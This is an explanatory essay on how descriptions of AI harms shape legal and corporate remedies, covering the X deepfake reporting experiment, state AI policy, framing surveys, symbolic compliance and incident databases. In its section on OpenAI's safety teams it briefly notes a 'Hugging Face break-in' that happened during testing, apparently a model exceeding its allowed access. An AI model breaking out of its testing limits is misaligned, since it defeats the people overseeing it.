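In most disputes over AI harm, the remedy matches the description. Legislators who called sexual deepfakes a crime passed criminal laws, and families who called ChatGPT a defective product sued for damages. People may describe the harm first and then look for a remedy that fits, or they may first see which laws they can use and describe the harm accordingly. To tell which happens, researchers need to vary the description while keeping the harm the same, and one group has run an experiment close to that.

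### Fifty images and two complaint forms

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested how X handles reports of sexual deepfakes. They used an AI model to make nude pictures of five invented women, and checked with facial-recognition and image-search services that the faces did not match real people. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, for 50 posts in total.

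The researchers reported each post separately, writing as the woman in the picture. They reported 25 posts through X's form for non-consensual nudity, saying that the photo was of them and that they did not consent to it. They reported the other 25 through the copyright form, saying that they owned the copyright.

| | Reported as non-consensual nudity | Reported as copyright infringement |
|---|---|---|
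| Posts X removed within three weeks | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Time to removal | None removed | About 13 to 25 hours, 20 on average |
| Accounts X suspended | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, temporarily |
| Source of the rule | X's own policy | Federal law |

X's policy at the time banned sexual deepfakes and called for permanently suspending the original poster. The company had therefore already accepted the description in the first 25 reports, at least in its written rules.

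The law behind the two forms explains the difference better. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law from 1998, protects a website from copyright claims over its users' posts only if it removes material promptly after a proper notice. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. Section 230 does not cover copyright, but it did protect X from most lawsuits over nude images that users posted. In 2024, no federal law required the company to remove those images.

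The label mattered because it determined which law applied. Reporting the picture as a copyright violation got it removed because copyright law imposes a duty and a penalty. If Congress had imposed the same duty for nudity, the other 25 reports would probably have worked too.

The copyright description succeeded even though it was the less accurate of the two. X apparently did not ask whether anyone can own the copyright in an AI-made image, which is doubtful under US law. Real victims would have more trouble using copyright. The photographer usually owns the copyright in a photo, so a woman may have no claim to a picture that someone else took. X also gives the complainant's full name and street address to the person who posted the image, who may be her abuser.

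The two groups of reports differed in more than the law behind them. In early trials X asked for more information when a copyright report was brief, so the researchers made the final copyright reports longer and more formal. They also sent them about a week later than the nudity reports. The nudity form required official identification, which an invented woman can't have, so X might have treated those reports as unproven, although it never replied to say so. X may also have more staff and software for copyright, since it gets more than 150,000 such notices a year. But it probably built that system because ignoring the notices would have been expensive.

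The 25 removals out of 25 are weaker evidence than they look, because X removed the copies of each woman's picture within minutes of one another, which suggests that it made about five decisions instead of 25. The result is still convincing, because if the form made no difference and X removed five of the ten batches at random, the chance of it picking all five copyright batches would be 1 in 252.

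### The same test after the Take It Down Act

Since May 2026 the Take It Down Act has also put a federal duty behind nudity reports, giving platforms 48 hours to remove the images. If legal duty explains the 2024 result, X should now meet that deadline. If X was responding to something particular to copyright, such as a better-staffed department, many reported nudes would stay up.

X's help page *US Take It Down Act* describes a new reporting route named after the Act. People in the US can use it without an account, and X promises to remove images within 48 hours of a valid report. For *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline and found some way to report a sexual deepfake on all but Apple's App Store. It did not test whether anyone acted on the reports.

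Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 2024 experiment on removals. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a November study of Grok's images on X, still relies on it for evidence about removals. In May, Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged companies to add Take It Down figures to their regular transparency reports. Publishing those figures would make some of this testing unnecessary.

The lead researcher, Qiwei Li, concluded from the first experiment: "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't" (quoted in Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*). Li added that victims still have to find the images themselves. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that platforms close to the Trump administration, X in particular, may face few consequences whether or not they comply. If she is right, rerunning the experiment on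 X could show that a federal duty without enforcement works little better than the company's old policy.

### North Carolina's one enacted remedy

Li and colleagues tested the law as it stood in 2024. Legislators can change the law, so it also matters which harms they choose to act on. Gaikwad and colleagues studied this in North Carolina. They read 49 AI governance documents from 19 states, 31 of them about North Carolina. They also interviewed nine members of the council that advises the state on AI, five before the state released its AI roadmap in July 2026 and four in the weeks after. For the harms in the state's documents, they recorded the strongest remedy on offer and its legal status on 8 September 2026.

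| Harm | Strongest remedy | Status | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made sexual images of children, and fake private images | Felony charges for images of children. For private images, damages and an order to destroy the image | In force | The offender |
| Other deepfake harms to individuals | Criminal charges and a right to sue | Stalled bill | Whoever made or shared the fake |
| AI safety incidents | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours | Stalled bill | The developer |
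| AI in decisions about benefits | A person makes the final decision | Advice only | The agency |
| Other public concerns about agencies' AI | A feedback channel that staff read | Advice only | The agency |

The only AI-specific remedy with legal force is a 2024 law on sexual images. The harm it covers involves a deliberate offender and an identifiable victim. Deborah Stone argued that such stories of intentional harm are the easiest to turn into policy.

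People judged by the state's own AI have no AI-specific right to invoke. State policy directs agencies to notify anyone an AI system may affect, but under its terms this creates no enforceable right. Someone refused public assistance can use the ordinary appeal, through county and state hearings and then to a court. But a person who doesn't know that AI played a part has little reason to raise it.

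The interviews suggest that the remedies depended on legal powers and capacity, although they appear to follow from the frame. The governor could order agencies to list their AI systems without the legislature's help, but only the legislature can create a right to sue, and the two bills with enforcement powers have not advanced since 2025. One council member said that some commitments "would require too much effort and human capacity" from those who would have to carry them out. The state can enforce a law against people who make sexual deepfakes with its existing police and courts, but a right to contest the state's own decisions would require new staff and expose the state to lawsuits.

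The study can't show which of these explanations is right, because one enacted law is not enough to show what laws of that kind have in common. Gaikwad and colleagues call the link between intent and enforcement a descriptive pattern. They point out that the agency behind a benefits decision is easy to identify, and that one of the stalled bills would regulate developers without alleging bad intent. The other 18 states contributed only one report each. The researchers did not interview residents and have no record of who campaigned for the 2024 law.

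### Experiments on public opinion

Frames might also work more slowly, by changing what voters want their legislators to do. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments by the FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that advises non-profits on how to talk about social problems. The experiments involved 7,867 US adults, with about 225 in each group. Some read a short message about AI for at least 30 seconds, a control group read nothing, and everyone then answered the same questions. The surveys ran from July 2022 to March 2023, so they began before ChatGPT was released.

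The published effects range from about 2 to 7 percent. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5 percent higher than in the control group after a message that AI "echoes" the interests of powerful people, but only 1.75 percent higher after a similar message about society's biases that didn't mention power. Agreement that AI is unbiased was 4 percent lower after another message, about AI amplifying bias. The institute tested dozens of messages at the usual 5 percent significance level, at which about one comparison in 20 would appear significant by chance even if the messages had no effect.

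All three surveys also asked about support for policies, including, in the later two, a right to sue companies whose AI causes harm. But the published charts show only changes in how people understand AI. The evidence about remedies comes from interviews in which people who had read about the power behind AI discussed solutions such as open data and stricter regulation of the industry. That round had only 50 interviews and no control group. The institute also tested a message about rights against ones about justice and fairness, and only justice appears in its recommendations.

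The FrameWorks Institute reports that Americans already tend to blame harm from AI on "bad actors" who misuse the technology, not on the company that built it or the market it was built for. This finding is more useful for explaining real laws, because that habit would make it easy to win support for punishing people who make deepfakes and much harder to win support for regulating the companies.

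Some researchers who study bias worry that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines about catastrophic risk, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none.

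The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale of 1 to 5. Worry about present harms stayed higher than worry about catastrophe and did not consistently fall. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a scale of 1 to 10. That result just missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

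This is good evidence that scary headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about bias, but much weaker evidence about governments, which have limited staff and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Britain's AI institute turned away from bias in 2025, a move that did not require public concern about the subject to fall.

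Both sets of experiments also measured opinion only right after people had read a few paragraphs. Outside experiments, people encounter frames for years, often alongside competing ones, so the effects could be larger or could cancel out.

### Rival explanations

At least four factors other than the frame could explain why a harm gets the remedy it does. Each fits some cases well and others badly.

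| Explanation | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Legal shields and openings | State attorneys general sued xAI and OpenAI under consumer laws they could already enforce | California passed two laws on election deepfakes, and a judge struck down both |
| Lobbying | California gave up SB 1047's duty of care and passed a disclosure law that industry found easier to accept | Minnesota legislators almost unanimously made the makers of "nudify" tools liable |
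| Visible victims | Elliston Berry's case helped Congress pass the Take It Down Act | Eric Loomis had a name and a lawyer, but won only a printed warning for other defendants |
| A ready-made instrument | Denmark's government proposed protecting faces and voices through copyright law | Colorado's 2024 AI Act created a new kind of duty |

The legal explanation is strongest for people who must work with existing law, including most victims and prosecutors. The X experiment is the clearest evidence for it. Florida's attorney general also changed his description of ChatGPT when he moved from criminal to consumer law. The explanation is weaker for legislators, who can write new laws and sometimes ignore the obstacles. California legislators passed laws despite the shields, which then determined which ones survived.

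Visible victims seem to explain how quickly legislators act, while the account of what caused the harm explains more about which remedy they choose. Sexual deepfakes and suicides linked to chatbots both had young victims whose families spoke in public, and both led to new American laws within about two years of the best-known cases. But a deepfake usually has an individual offender, and legislators responded mainly by creating crimes. The chatbot deaths had no individual offender, and California and New York put duties on companies. This comparison is the best evidence that the description of a harm affects the remedy, but it covers only two kinds of harm, and the companies' power to change their chatbots may explain part of the difference.

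Lobbying mostly affects how much a remedy costs the industry. One of the stalled North Carolina bills, for example, would shield AI developers by making professionals such as lawyers solely responsible to their clients for errors made with AI. Lobbying is hard to separate from framing, since much of a lobbyist's work is persuading legislators to see a harm in a particular way. The council members Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed disagreed about the industry's aims. One described companies as "begging for guardrails", and another warned of the "enormous influence" of the large model providers.

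The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that advocates often have a solution first and then wait for a problem to attach it to. A lot of AI policy fits this pattern. The Take It Down Act's removal duty closely resembles the copyright procedure that X followed in 2024. Officials also copy one another. One North Carolina council member asked, "Who else has done this?", and inventories of government AI systems appear in the plans of both Oklahoma and Texas. An inventory is attractive because an existing office can keep it, whatever the problem is, while a complaints process that can overturn decisions is harder to copy.

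Borrowing a familiar law helps because judges, officials and companies already know how it works. The 2024 experiment suggests that X could remove an image within a day once such a law required it. But the law may not fit the harm. A procedure designed to protect a film studio's sales can leave someone humiliated by a fake image to find every copy herself.

### Frames that people choose for advantage

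Companies and campaigners choose the frames that help them. In July 2026 xAI sued a user, blaming him for sexual images, then invoked free speech in a suit over Minnesota's ban on nudify tools. Neither position makes xAI responsible for what Grok produces. The two are compatible, since a company can condemn illegal images of children and still object to a ban that covers lawful pictures.

A frame can serve someone's interests and still be right, so a judge has to decide whether Minnesota's law is too broad regardless of why xAI complained.

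Campaigners choose their frames with similar care. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people for a group of organisations that want the public to press for regulation. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting support, and that concern rises when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. The FrameWorks Institute recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, partly because this draws attention away from fears of a takeover and leaves room to talk about injustice.

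The tactic in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* is risky for campaigners who mainly fear a catastrophe. If the description of a problem influences the remedy, voters who join the campaign because they worry about their jobs may ask for retraining and unemployment pay. Legislators could grant both without limiting the most capable models.

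## Which remedies lasted, and which were for show?

A remedy can be both long-lasting and for show. An office, for example, can keep its budget and its statute for decades while the harm continues as before. A fair test therefore has to measure both whether a remedy is built to last and whether it has any effect.

### Six checks

1. *Legal force.* Anyone who ignores the remedy can face a penalty or a court order.
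2. *Its own staff and money.* Somebody has the job and a budget for it, instead of fitting it in among other duties.
3. *A way for outsiders to set it in motion.* A harmed person can start the process without the permission of those who run it.
4. *A record of use.* The remedy has produced results in real cases, such as a conviction, a removal or a changed product.
5. *Survival.* It has outlasted a change of government or, at a company, a change of owner or leadership.
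6. *A measured change in the harm.* Somebody has compared the harm with and without the remedy.

The US car safety agency passes all six tests. It can order recalls, has its own budget, and accepts petitions from the public to investigate a defect. It has survived every change of president since Johnson, and its researchers have estimated how many lives particular safety features have saved.

The table compares eleven remedies for AI harm on the same checks. Four have been in force for less than a year, too short to judge their use, survival or effect. One is Illinois's amended Human Rights Act. Since 1 January 2026 it has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notices about AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group.

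| Remedy | Legal force | Own staff and money | Outsiders can start it | Record of use | Survived a change at the top | Measured change in the harm | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring-audit law | Yes | Partly | Partly | Little | Yes | None measured | Lasting, mostly for show so far |
| Illinois's ban on discriminatory AI in employment | Yes | Partly | Yes | Too new | Too new | Too new | Too new |
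| Meta's system for delivering housing ads | Until June 2026 | Partly | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Worked, may have ended |
| Dutch algorithm oversight unit | Partly | Yes | Partly | Reports only | Yes | None measured | Lasting, little effect shown |
| South Korea's deepfake offences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None measured | Lasting, effect unknown |
| US 48-hour removal rule | Yes | Partly | Yes | Too new | Too new | Too new | Too new |
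| California's companion chatbot law | Yes | No, relies on private suits | Yes | Too new | Too new | Too new | Too new |
| OpenAI's retrained replies and parental controls | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not tested | Company's own test | In use, at the company's discretion |
| AI companies' safety frameworks | Partly, since 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but weakened | None measured | In use, easily loosened |
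| Britain's AI Security Institute | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with a narrower remit | None measured | Lasting, but dependent on cooperation |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Too new | Too new | Too new | Too new |

None of the eleven passes every check. They fail the last one most often, usually because nobody has tried to measure the harm.

### Three scores open to dispute

Supporters of New York City's audit law could argue that it was mostly for show only under the department's old management. In January DLA Piper expected the state Comptroller's criticism to increase pressure for stricter enforcement, and the city has since given the department a new commissioner and more staff. WilmerHale reports that the new commissioner has subpoena power and has been willing to seek large payments and hold individuals liable.

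But much of that energy concerns consumers. The mayor and the commissioner support a bill, introduced on 12 November, that would let the department act faster against businesses that take unfair advantage of customers. The bill would do little for job applicants, who are not customers.

The audit law also lets employers keep using a tool after a bad audit, a weakness that better enforcement can't fix. The score should rise if the department starts finding and fining employers that never posted an audit. No fines are known so far.

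Meta's ad system is the opposite case, with the best evidence of effect in the table but a doubtful future. The evidence is about who saw housing ads, not who found a home, and the system sometimes changed the mix of viewers by showing the ads to fewer people. That mix is still a reasonable measure of the harm, because the government's complaint was about ads that skipped some groups. The survival score of "unclear" is harder to defend, since Meta may still be running the system. But advertisers and users have no way to check, and a remedy that Meta could switch off unnoticed can't yet be counted as having survived the end of court oversight.

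South Korea's offences pass five checks, but there isn't enough evidence to judge the sixth, their effect on the harm. Some people would count the hundreds of teenagers police have caught as a pass, but arrests also rise when victims become more willing to go to the police. The effect will stay unknown until someone runs a yearly survey asking pupils whether anyone has made a fake of them, including fakes they didn't report.

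### How compliance becomes a show

The sociologist and legal scholar Lauren Edelman spent much of her career on a related puzzle. Nearly every large American company has an anti-discrimination policy, yet women and minorities remain scarce in senior jobs. Edelman, in *Working law*, her 2016 book, traced part of the explanation to the vagueness of the law. She called the process *legal endogeneity*, meaning that the organisations a law regulates help to decide what the law means. It works like this:

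1. Congress bans discrimination in general terms, as it did in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, without listing what an employer must do.
2. Employers respond with visible structures, such as an equal-opportunity office, a grievance procedure or a training course. Personnel experts have a reason to exaggerate the legal risk, because it makes their advice more valuable.
3. The structures spread until every respectable company has them, whether or not they change who gets hired.
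4. Company lawyers present them in court as evidence of good faith, and judges begin to accept them without asking whether they work.
5. Other companies then copy the structures because they succeed in court.

*The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, the Harvard sociologist Frank Dobbin's review of the book, explains that harassment law followed this path. Judges first mentioned grievance procedures in passing, then treated them as relevant, and in two 1998 decisions the Supreme Court accepted them as part of an employer's defence. An employer cannot use this defence if a supervisor fired or demoted the victim, and must also show that she unreasonably failed to complain.

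*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred fairness from the mere presence of such structures, most often when the employee had little clout and when the case depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as a manager's intent.

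Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same cases to see who won. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on a structure without examining whether it worked. The association was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. This is a correlation, and some judges may have already decided that the employer was innocent and then cited its policies in support. But a judge who reached that view on other evidence could still have asked whether the policies worked.

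The theory allows for some internal structures to be useful. Krieger and colleagues cite research on federal contractors that signed agreements with goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities. The government held the companies to account for these agreements, which increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. A company with such an agreement can't satisfy its regulator by pointing to a training course, because it has to reach a number by a date.

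In 1991 the economists John Donohue and James Heckman concluded that federal civil rights pressure had contributed substantially to Black workers' gains after 1965 in the South, where employers had openly excluded them. Given that evidence, Edelman goes too far in asking, as Dobbin reports, whether the country might have been better off without the 1964 Act because activists might then have won a stronger one. The Act seems to have worked best against open discrimination, while symbolic structures are most useful to employers where discrimination is hidden.

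Privacy law and corporate ethics programs show a similar pattern. Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) drew on interviews with engineers, privacy staff and executives at software vendors to argue that training courses, audits and paper trails were standing in for real protection of people's data. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* describes a study of America's thousand largest companies in the 1990s, which found that most had adopted low-cost measures such as ethics codes but varied widely in whether they put them into practice. Ruster sees the same gap between adoption and practice in companies' principles for responsible AI.

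AI hiring audits could follow the same path in court. An employer accused of bias could present its published audit as proof of fairness, even if the auditor left out half the applicants for lack of data. No court seems to have decided how much weight such an audit deserves. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have written the defence into the statute, skipping the slow process in Edelman's sequence by which courts come to accept it. A company that met the Act's paperwork duties would have been legally presumed to have taken reasonable care. The legislature replaced the Act before it took effect. California's SB 53 also lets companies write much of their own standard, although the state can fine them for breaking it.

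### Ethics boards and safety teams

Companies can also create symbolic structures before any law exists. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-person outside council to advise it on subjects such as facial recognition and fairness. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

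Google said it would find other ways to get outside opinions, and its internal reviewers continued to make decisions under its published AI principles. In February 2025 it removed from those principles a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. The council would have failed all six checks, and the arrangements that replaced it could not stop the company from rewriting its own rules.

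OpenAI's Superalignment team is a harder case because it did real work. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to find out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The team published research on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI funded outside researchers. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune reported that the team never received its promised share of computing power. Nobody could legally force OpenAI to keep that promise.

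OpenAI moved the Superalignment team's researchers to other teams. Its board also created a Safety and Security Committee, which at first included the chief executive, Sam Altman. He left it in September 2024, and the committee gained the power to delay a release. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments about the committee when they agreed not to oppose OpenAI's conversion to a more conventional company. Delaware's terms included the committee's power to halt a release. The committee is more secure than the Superalignment team was because two states now have an interest in it, but it did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.

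A voluntary board can have influence if its members are prepared to leave. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, accepted its ethics board's advice in 2019 not to put facial recognition on the cameras. In 2022 it announced a plan to use Taser-armed drones to stop school shootings, against the board's advice. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project, though members can apply that kind of pressure only once.

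### What happened after recorded AI incidents

Two studies published in 2025 looked at what follows AI harm across many cases. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues examined 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection that volunteers compile mostly from news reports. They read 200 incidents closely to identify ten kinds of response, then used a language model to search the whole set for them, allowing more than one per incident.

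| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Statement by those responsible | 51% |
| Investigation | 34% |
| Start of legal action | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11% |
| Penalty, such as a fine or criminal charge | 11% |
| Change to the AI system's design | 11% |
| Public outcry | 9% |
| Change in law or policy, including company policy | 7% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| End of a product or feature | 4% |

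Statements from the responsible party were about eight times as common as compensation. Payments varied widely. DoorDash paid $2.5 million over misleading tipping practices, while a court in Milan ordered Google to pay €3,800 to an entrepreneur whose reputation its search suggestions had damaged. Companies made 109 of the 112 design changes, usually at their own discretion, and regulators imposed 101 of the 114 penalties. Affected users appeared mostly as people who complained or sued, and they had almost no part in deciding what happened next.

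Xiao and colleagues group the responses under four goals. They count a remedy (a penalty, compensation or removal) in 25 percent of incidents and reform in 20 percent. A preprint of the study gives 15 percent for remedy and 28 percent for reform, so the figures for single responses are safer to use than the totals for each goal.

Those single figures are also uncertain, because the language model matched human readers on 87 percent of the judgements compared. Even a few mistakes matter when a response is rare. If the model wrongly reported compensation in 3 percent of the incidents that had none, those errors would account for about 30 of the 65 cases.

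The true rate of compensation is probably higher than 6 percent, though compensation is still far less common than press statements. The data end in late 2024, when Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI was a few weeks old, so the study records her case as a legal action. She settled in January 2026. Other recent cases will have ended in payments too, and companies often settle in private.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the AI Incident Database, which held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them. The database's editors had started to tag official responses from the companies involved, hoping that engineers would learn from one another's failures as airlines do. Of the 163 tagged reports, which covered 48 incidents, only five were official responses from the system's maker or user, and those five gave almost no detail about what would change.

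The response also seemed to depend on who was hurt. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, the company published a blog post. When one of its products harmed another organisation, it opened an inquiry within a month. Harm by governments drew very little reaction. The researchers found one tagged response, about the Detroit police, who tightened their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. They found no responses in cases where another business had deployed a big technology company's language model.

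Surprisingly, incidents in which nobody knew who had made or used the AI system drew responses more often than those in which one organisation had done both. About 14 of the 90 anonymous incidents drew a response, or 15 percent, compared with less than 4 percent when one organisation had made and used the system. Anonymous incidents were 9.4 percent of the database but 29 percent of the incidents with responses. Four in five of them involved deepfakes, and the responses came from parents, schools, police and legislators.

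In the best-documented case, girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned in October 2023 that fake nudes of them were circulating. The police never recovered the images. Parents organised meetings, and a 14-year-old and her mother went to Washington to lobby for a federal law. New Jersey made harmful deepfakes a crime in April 2025.

Richards and colleagues think the lack of recourse drove these demands. Someone hurt by a known company can complain to it, sue it or wait for its statement, and the matter may stop there. A girl who can't identify the boy who made the picture has nobody to pursue, so her family asks for a new law. They add that public debate mostly ignored the social media companies that let people post such images anonymously, while legislators targeted the unknown offender.

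The explanation is plausible, but the data can't establish it. When there was no company to respond, the editors seem to have tagged other people's reactions instead, which would inflate the rate for anonymous cases. Three incidents supplied a large share of the tagged reports. And because most of the anonymous cases were deepfakes, the study can't separate the effect of an unknown maker from public anger about sexual images of schoolgirls. It would be fairer to compare anonymous deepfakes with ones whose maker was known from the start.

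### First steps and idle powers

Defenders of disclosure laws and voluntary standards object that people who judge these measures harshly misunderstand how regulation develops. Companies wrote safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and California made large developers publish and follow such frameworks from 2026. In 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would mark AI-generated content, and marking is now a legal duty in Europe. In both cases, legislators had a tested practice to copy.

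Disclosure can also change behaviour without further law. Since the late 1980s, a US law has required factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals, but it sets no limit on the amounts. Reported releases of the main chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Disclosure can't explain the whole drop, because factories estimated their own figures and other pollution rules became stricter during those years. But neighbours and investors did use the figures.

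Those reports gave an amount for every factory above a certain size, so readers could compare plants with each other and from year to year. New York's audits allow neither comparison, because employers decide whether to publish and auditors differ in how they handle missing data. A disclosure law is more likely to be a first step if outsiders can find out who has failed to disclose.

The first step may take the place of the second. Edelman's court cases are a warning, since the structures that employers built early on later helped them win. Legislators can reduce this risk by stating that an audit or a published framework is no defence, or by setting a mandatory date for reviewing the law.

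The opposite objection is that legal force guarantees very little. New York's department had a statute, fines and, in the Comptroller's view, the power to investigate, but it waited for complaints. The federal employment discrimination agency received about 80,000 complaints a year when Dobbin wrote, yet he reports that only a small fraction of complainants gained anything. Nearly half said their employer had retaliated. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models, although it can't compel anyone.

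Legal powers still matter. The institute depends on invitations, which a company with something to hide can withhold. An idle regulator can start work under a new commissioner without new legislation, as may be about to happen in New York. But it is safer not to depend on one official's energy. When a complaint cited copyright, X removed nude images within about a day without a regulator's involvement. A private person could start the process, and ignoring her would have been expensive for X.
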